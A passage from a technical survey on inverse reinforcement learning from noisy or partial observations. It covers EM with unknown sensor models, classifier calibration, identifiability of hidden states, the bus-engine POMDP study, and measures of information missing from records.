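| 0.65 | 0.33 | −0.69 | −61.09 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −∞ | −61.73 |

In the first four rows, the fitted model predicts exactly the reports that the observer received, so the observer cannot tell from the data whether the model is wrong. In the fourth row, the observer concludes that the agent prefers the right-hand road, and acting on this conclusion loses 1.39 under the true reward. The sensor model is incompatible with the data only in the last row, where it predicts at least 75 percent "left" reports for every value of p. But 100 reports are too few to reveal the problem, because they are only 1.9 times less probable under the fitted model than under the correct one.

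More data make the problem worse. With 10,000 reports and a believed rate of 0.50, the estimate is still 0.67, but its standard error falls to 0.015, so the observer would be confident in a range that excludes the true value by a wide margin.

A wrong model of the world has the same effect. In the earlier example, the agent's two actions lead to the market with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and it uses each equally often, so it arrives there 55 percent of the time. An observer who believes that the first action succeeds only 80 percent of the time solves 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.55 and gets p = 0.58 instead of 0.5, and the fit is again perfect.

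### Letting EM learn the sensor as well

If the sensor's error rates are unknown, EM can estimate them too. With a known sensor, the term U in the lower bound did not depend on any fitted parameter, so it could be ignored. Now U depends on the error rates, so the M-step must maximise it as well. It does this by setting P(ω|X) to the expected number of times that X produced ω, divided by the expected number of times that X occurred.

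At the fork, estimating the sensor's error rates along with p fails even if the observer starts with the correct rates. From p = 0.5, the first E-step attributes 50.9 of the 70 "left" reports and 6.7 of the 30 "right" reports to left turns, for a total of 57.6, so p becomes 0.576, as before. But the M-step now also changes the sensor's rate of "left" reports to 50.9/57.6 = 0.88 after a left turn and 19.1/42.4 = 0.45 after a right turn. The model then predicts exactly 70 percent "left" reports, so EM stops after one round. With the sensor's rates held at their correct values, the model would still have predicted too few "left" reports, and p would have kept rising to 0.80.

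This happens because there is only one equation for three unknowns: the chance p that the agent turns left, the chance h of a "left" report after a left turn, and the chance f of a "left" report after a right turn. Any values that satisfy h·p + f·(1 − p) = 0.7 fit equally well, including p = 1 and h = 0.7, which describe an agent that always turns left. The same problem arises if the observer sees only states and tries to learn the transition probabilities along with the policy, since the states depend on the two only through the sum Σₐ P(a|s)·T(s′|s,a).

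Calibrating the sensor supplies the missing equations. Suppose that in the observer's tests, the sensor reports "left" for 80 of 100 known left turns and 30 of 100 known right turns. Fitting the test data together with the sensor's reports on the agent gives p = 0.80 again. Because the calibration has its own sampling error, the standard error of p with 100 reports on the agent rises from 0.09 to 0.11. More reports on the agent would reduce it, but not below 0.067 unless the observer also tests the sensor more.

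### Correcting a classifier for its training data

The sensor is often a trained classifier, which its developers have in a sense already calibrated by training it on labelled examples. But its probabilities also depend on the proportion of each class in the training data. At the fork, a classifier trained on equal numbers of left and right turns therefore returns 0.727 and 0.222 whatever the agent's policy.

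Bogert corrects this by dividing out the training mix and putting the model's own probabilities in its place:

P(X|r) ∝ P_train(X|r) · P(X) / P_train(X)

Here r is the raw reading, such as an image. The true P(X) depends on the policy, so the observer uses its current estimate of P(X) and repeats the correction in every E-step. After a report of "left", the balanced classifier gives odds of 8 to 3 in favour of a left turn. With p = 0.80, the observer multiplies these odds by 4, which gives 32 to 3, or a probability of 0.914. Bayes' rule gives the same result with the known sensor, so EM again converges to p = 0.80.

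The correction depends on knowing the training mix. Suppose the developers used 70 percent left turns, but the observer thinks the set was balanced. The classifier's odds are then 7/3 times too favourable to a left turn, and EM moves p to 1 and θ towards infinity. The correction also assumes that images of each class look the same in use as in training. If the lighting changes, the classifier's implied error rates change, and dividing out the training mix doesn't correct for this.

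When a classifier returns only a label, Bogert treats the label as the reading and takes its error rates from the classifier's measured performance. For this the observer needs recall, the share of real left turns that the classifier labels "left", because it is a property of the sensor. Precision, the share of "left" labels that are correct, changes with the agent's policy. For the fork's usual sensor, precision is 0.73 if p = 0.5 and 0.91 if p = 0.8.

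### Estimating error rates from confidence scores

Arora and colleagues used confidence scores to estimate an unknown sensor in their 2023 method, RIMEO. The observer watches a person sort onions through two neural networks, which label each moment with a state and an action and attach a score to the label. A full table of error rates would need an entry for every pair of true and perceived labels, so RIMEO describes each label by a few yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished. It assumes that the sensor gets each feature j right with probability P(ψⱼ), independently of the others:

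P(perceived|true) ≈ Π P(ψⱼ) over features perceived correctly · Π (1 − P(ψⱼ)) over the rest

RIMEO averages the networks' scores for each label and requires the product of the label's feature probabilities to match that average. Among the probabilities that meet this requirement, it picks those with the highest entropy. For example, if a label has two features and an average score of 0.81, the observer takes 0.81 as the chance that both features are right, and the highest-entropy solution makes each one correct with probability 0.9. The observer then runs the usual EM with this sensor model, and updates both the model and the reward as new recordings arrive.

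Arora and colleagues ran a simulation in which three of the eight features had a 30 percent chance of error and the rest had none. In every session, RIMEO estimated these rates more accurately than a simpler baseline, which assumes that the perceived labels are correct and counts how often each feature appears. On recordings of a real person, RIMEO's policy eventually chose the person's action in 96 percent of states, compared with about 70 percent for the baseline and at most 48 percent for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

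A simulated robot arm also sorted 24 onions, half of them blemished. It put 8 blemished onions in the bin with either policy, along with 1 good onion using RIMEO's policy and 3 using the baseline's. This difference of two onions means little, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance 59 percent of the time, so the result for individual states is better evidence.

The weak point in RIMEO is the confidence score, which is a classifier's probability for a state given an image. The score therefore reflects the mix of states in the training data, which Bogert's correction removes but RIMEO does not. Networks can also be overconfident. Arora and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in likelihood, but they assume that the averaged scores approach the true error rates as data accumulate. If a network is always 95 percent sure but right only 70 percent of the time, the average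 converges to 0.95 rather than 0.70. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption may not hold, and suggest this as one reason the learned sensor never matched the true one exactly.

### Readings that come from something else

A sensor can also be accurate about the wrong object. A camera that tracks a blue gripper will respond to a passer-by in a blue shirt, and error rates measured in an empty room do not cover this. Bogert and Doshi (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, give every reading a hidden label Z for its source, which is either the agent or one of a known list of other objects. The vision system supplies a rough probability η(Z) for each source, based for instance on the size of the blue patch. The model combines this with how likely each source is to produce the reading:

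P(Z = agent | ω, s, a) ∝ η(agent) · P(ω|s,a)

P(Z = object e | ω) ∝ η(e) · P_e(ω)

Suppose the vision system at the fork assigns a 60 percent probability that a "left" report came from the agent, and that a passer-by would trigger "left" half the time. The report then has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 if the agent went left and 0.38 if it went right. The model keeps the report but gives it less weight, because the report favours a left turn by only 1.8 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for one that certainly came from the agent.

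The E-step now fills in the states, the actions and all the labels by sampling. It also re-estimates the sensor model, starting from counts from recordings made without the other objects, where the true states are known. Re-estimation lets the observer use readings that nobody planned for. In one test, a mirror stood behind a simulated onion-sorting robot, and the observer could learn what the robot's reflection looked like and use it when someone blocked the direct view.

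Bogert and Doshi added up to 13 distracting objects to a small grid world with 40 readings per step. Each object produced as many readings as the agent, so with 13 objects only about 3 of the 40 readings came from the agent. With exact sensor models but no information about the readings' sources, the observer did very well with up to six objects. With an estimated sensor model and rough source probabilities, it did nearly as well with 13 objects as if it had seen the true trajectories. Rough knowledge of where each reading came from was therefore more useful than an exact sensor model. In the onion-sorting test, the observer with the estimated sensor model and rough source probabilities reached very low error after four trajectories, while methods that decoded or filtered the readings first did not improve with more data.

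One detail of the algorithm could cause trouble elsewhere. In each round it replaces the sensor counts α by

α ← c·(newly inferred counts) + (1 − c)·α

where c is a small constant. The calibration counts lose a fraction c of their weight every round, so by the time the sensor has converged they have almost none. Meanwhile, the policy stays fixed. At the fork, starting from p = 0.5, the sensor would adjust until it explained the 70 reports with p = 0.5, and the next M-step would return p = 0.5 again. Many readings per step and several steps per trajectory probably prevented this in the tests.

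*Expert-Guided POMDP Learning for Data-Efficient Modeling in Healthcare* (Locatelli, Hommersom and colleagues, 2025) avoids this fading by adding the prior information again in every M-step. The method learns how a patient's hidden condition changes, using rules from medical experts to generate extra counts. With three simulated patients and five time steps each, it reduced the error in the transition probabilities from 0.43 to 0.18 compared with standard EM. With more but noisier data, the error fell only from 0.29 to 0.26. The test somewhat favours the method because the "expert" was a model trained on a larger data set from the same simulator.

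The list of objects is the main practical limit of Bogert and Doshi's method. They compiled it by hand after reviewing the recording and left unknown objects to future work.

### Hidden states without names

With richer data, an observer can learn the sensor without calibration, but cannot tell from the data which hidden state is which. Suppose the sensor at the fork gives three independent reports per turn. The observer then has three independent frequencies for its three unknowns. Both p = 0.8, h = 0.8, f = 0.3 and p = 0.2, h = 0.3, f = 0.8 reproduce those frequencies. The second solution swaps the names of the two roads, so it describes an agent that prefers the right and a sensor that usually gets the turn wrong.

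Statisticians usually regard this relabelling as harmless. Petrie proved in 1969 that, if the number of hidden states is known, the distribution of the readings determines almost every hidden Markov model up to relabelling. Allman, Matias and Rhodes showed in 2009 how many consecutive readings are enough. With two possible signals and r hidden states, the number is 2r − 1, or three for a model with two states.

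The phrase "almost every" excludes some simple cases. If the agent at the fork chooses independently each day and the sensor reports once a day, the reports are also independent, and a record of any length contains only one frequency. The theorems apply if the agent's choice depends on the previous day's. In general, the observer can separate a hidden state from the sensor's errors only if the state influences what happens next or produces several readings at once.

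In inverse reinforcement learning, the names of the states matter because the reward features refer to particular states. An observer who accepts the swapped solution estimates θ = −log 4 and takes the wrong road. Modest knowledge is enough to rule this solution out, such as knowing that the sensor reports "left" more often after left turns than after right turns. A known map also helps because a relabelling has to leave it unchanged, although a symmetrical corridor still allows a mirror image.

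EM produced three unnamed conditions, which Locatelli and colleagues had to match by hand to "healthy", "sick" and "critical" by comparing the readings each one generates with the known truth. With a real disease, a doctor would have to recognise the conditions instead.

### States that look the same

Relabelling changes only the names, but states that produce the same readings can leave the dynamics themselves undetermined. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, study a robot that tries actions at random and records what it senses. The robot knows its own actions, but begins without a list of states, transition probabilities or a sensor model. ("POMDP" is short for partially observable Markov decision process.)

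Their method starts from a table of how often each sequence of past readings precedes each sequence of future ones. Carlyle and Paz showed in 1971 that factorising such a table gives the transition and sensor matrices up to an unknown change of coordinates. To find the coordinates, the method uses actions whose transition matrices are invertible, so that the transitions can be cancelled. This leaves matrices whose eigenvalues are the probabilities of each reading in each state. If two states have the same probabilities under all these actions, their eigenvalues are equal, so the method can recover only how the system moves between groups of such states.

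No other method could do better in general from this kind of data, as Shaw and colleagues prove with an example. There are three states, and the robot's readings reveal only whether it is in state 1. One of its actions has different transition probabilities in two models, shown here after renumbering the second model's states to match:

| From | First model: to 1, 2, 3 | Second model: to 1, 2, 3 |
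|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400, 0.500, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.526, 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.500, 0.100, 0.400 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| 3 | 0, 0.500, 0.500 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

Starting from state 1, the chance of being there again after two such moves is 0.41 in both models, and after three moves it is 0.314 in both. The two models also match for every other sequence of actions, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

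A robot that only needs to predict its readings can use either model. But a reward for being in state 2 has a different value in each, which is a problem for learning or specifying such a reward. Shaw and colleagues also ran EM on their test problems. It consistently found models that predicted future readings correctly but had the wrong transition and sensor matrices, so correct predictions don't prove that the hidden part of a model is right.

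### An agent that cannot see the state either

The agent has so far known its own state. A maintenance manager who decides when to replace a bus engine does not, because mileage and inspections reveal the engine's condition only partly. Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, model such an agent. At each step it receives a reading z, which the observer also sees, and updates its belief x, the probability of each hidden state:

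x′(s′) ∝ Σ_s x(s) · P(z′,s′|z,s,a)

It then acts on the reading and the belief together, by the same softmax rule as before:

Q(z,x,a) = Σ_s x(s)·r(z,s,a) + γ·Σ_z′ P(z′|z,x,a)·V(z′,x′)

P(a|z,x) = exp( Q(z,x,a) − V(z,x) )

As in the economists' reading of the softmax formula, passing influences that only the agent sees account for the randomness.

This problem is in one respect easier than learning from a noisy view of a well-informed agent. The observer sees every action and every reading that the agent uses to form its belief, so for any candidate dynamics it can compute the belief exactly without knowing the policy, and there is no circular dependence. The log-likelihood is the sum of a term for the readings, which depends only on the dynamics, and a term for the actions. Chang and colleagues fit the dynamics first and then find the reward by gradient ascent. If the observer saw the agent's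 readings only through its own noisy sensor, the circular dependence would return, with beliefs in place of states.

The model assumes the agent knows the true dynamics. If a manager replaced engines late because of a mistaken belief that they rarely wear out, the observer would attribute the delay to the reward.

### The bus engines

Chang and colleagues applied the model to a well-known record of bus engine replacements. Rust's 1987 analysis of this record assumed that the manager sees the whole state. Their version adds a hidden condition, good or bad, that affects both running costs and monthly mileage. The log-likelihood rose from −4,495 to −3,819, and this gain of 676 is far more than about five extra parameters could produce by chance.

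The gain in fit does not measure how well the new model explains the manager's behaviour, because the total also includes the likelihood of the mileage. The old model treats each month's mileage as independent of the last, but the record shows strong correlation between months, so adding a hidden condition that persists would improve the fit even if the manager ignored it. The cost estimates are more relevant because they come from the manager's decisions. For an engine with 300,000 miles, the estimated monthly maintenance cost is about $28 in good condition and $120 in bad. In the model's units, the costs are 0.3 and 1.3, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2, so the difference is probably real.

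Condition names such as "bad" are again an interpretation. In the fitted model, buses in "bad" condition cover fewer miles. The hidden condition could be engine wear, or it could partly reflect someone moving the bus to a quieter route.

In a simulation of 3,000 buses over 100 months, the method recovered the transition and mileage probabilities to within 0.006 and the reward parameters to within 0.012. A model that assumed full observability fitted the same data much worse.

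### Do two periods of data determine the hidden dynamics?

Chang and colleagues state a theorem that the first two periods of data, including the agent's initial belief x₀, uniquely determine the hidden dynamics if the observer knows the number of hidden states and the dynamics are "not rank-1". (The rows of a rank-1 matrix are all multiples of one another.) By a second theorem, the reward can also be determined if the observer also knows the discount factor, the distribution of the passing influences, and the reward of one reference action in every hidden state.

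These conditions do not rule out relabelling the hidden states. Suppose there are two hidden states, x₀ gives each a probability of one half, and the reference action has the same reward in both. Swapping the states' names in the dynamics and the rewards leaves x₀, the reference reward, and the predicted readings and actions unchanged. Unless the two states behave identically, the original and swapped models are different solutions, so the theorem is false as stated. A known x₀ with unequal probabilities excludes this swap, because swapping would change x₀.

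There is another gap besides relabelling. Suppose z is a fair coin toss in every hidden state, and the reward does not depend on the hidden state. The hidden states can then follow any dynamics, including ones that are not rank-1, without affecting the data. The proof goes wrong at its first step, which is that two models predict the same first reading only if they agree on the reading probabilities in every hidden state. The data contain only an average of these probabilities, weighted by x₀. With equal weights, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give the same average as 0.6 and 0.5.

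The result holds under stronger conditions. The observer needs recordings that start from as many linearly independent known beliefs as there are hidden states. The observer can then work out the reading probabilities in each state from the first period. If, after every reading, the next reading's probabilities are also linearly independent across the hidden states, the observer can work out the transitions from the second period. The simulation met the first condition because each bus started with its own random belief.

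Chang and colleagues also consider an unknown x₀. They show that its influence fades as the recording grows, and conclude that the set of possible models shrinks to the true one. However, a relabelled model fits recordings of any length, so a longer recording cannot rule it out. In the bus application, a different assumption fixes the labels, namely that a replaced engine is always in good condition. With that assumption, the estimates were almost the same whether or not the observer knew x₀.

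### When the record leaves out what the agent knew

The opposite mismatch occurs when the agent saw more than the observer's record contains. For example, a doctor may treat two patients with identical charts differently. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would attribute the difference to poor choices, but an equally good explanation is that the doctor chose correctly using information missing from the record.

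*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adopts the second explanation and estimates how much information would have to be missing. The method first fits one reward r̄(x,a) to the recorded data x in the ordinary way. It then freezes this reward and gives each trajectory n its own adjustment:

rₙ(x,a) = r̄(x,a) + Σₖ κ(x,μₖ)·zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

Each κ(x,μₖ) is a bump centred on a point μₖ, so the numbers zₙ,ₖ,ₐ raise or lower the reward of action a near that point. A penalty keeps these numbers small, and their average total size per trajectory measures the missing information. With the shared reward r̄ frozen, only these adjustments can further improve the match to the agent's actions. The bumps have a fixed height, so the method cannot make z small and compensate with a large learned coefficient.

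In simulated navigation tasks, the measure increased with the amount of hidden information. It was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. In a simulator of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as the researchers removed more of the patient's data.

They also tested it on intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure:

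| Information in the record | Actions matched by ordinary method | Actions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| All recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |

Adding weakly predictive variables hardly changed the measure, while adding the useful ones more than halved it. So the measure depends on whether the variables matter for decisions, not just on how many are recorded.

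The third column is weaker evidence than it looks. Each hospital stay gets up to 120 adjustable numbers, fitted to that stay's own actions, so the match would improve even if doctors had chosen at random. The method would then count the randomness as missing information, because it assumes that the doctors acted almost optimally. It finds the smallest amount of missing information that could make this assumption true, but the data cannot show whether the assumption is true. Interpreting the 5.63 as a gap in the record rather than inconsistency among doctors therefore depends on that assumption.
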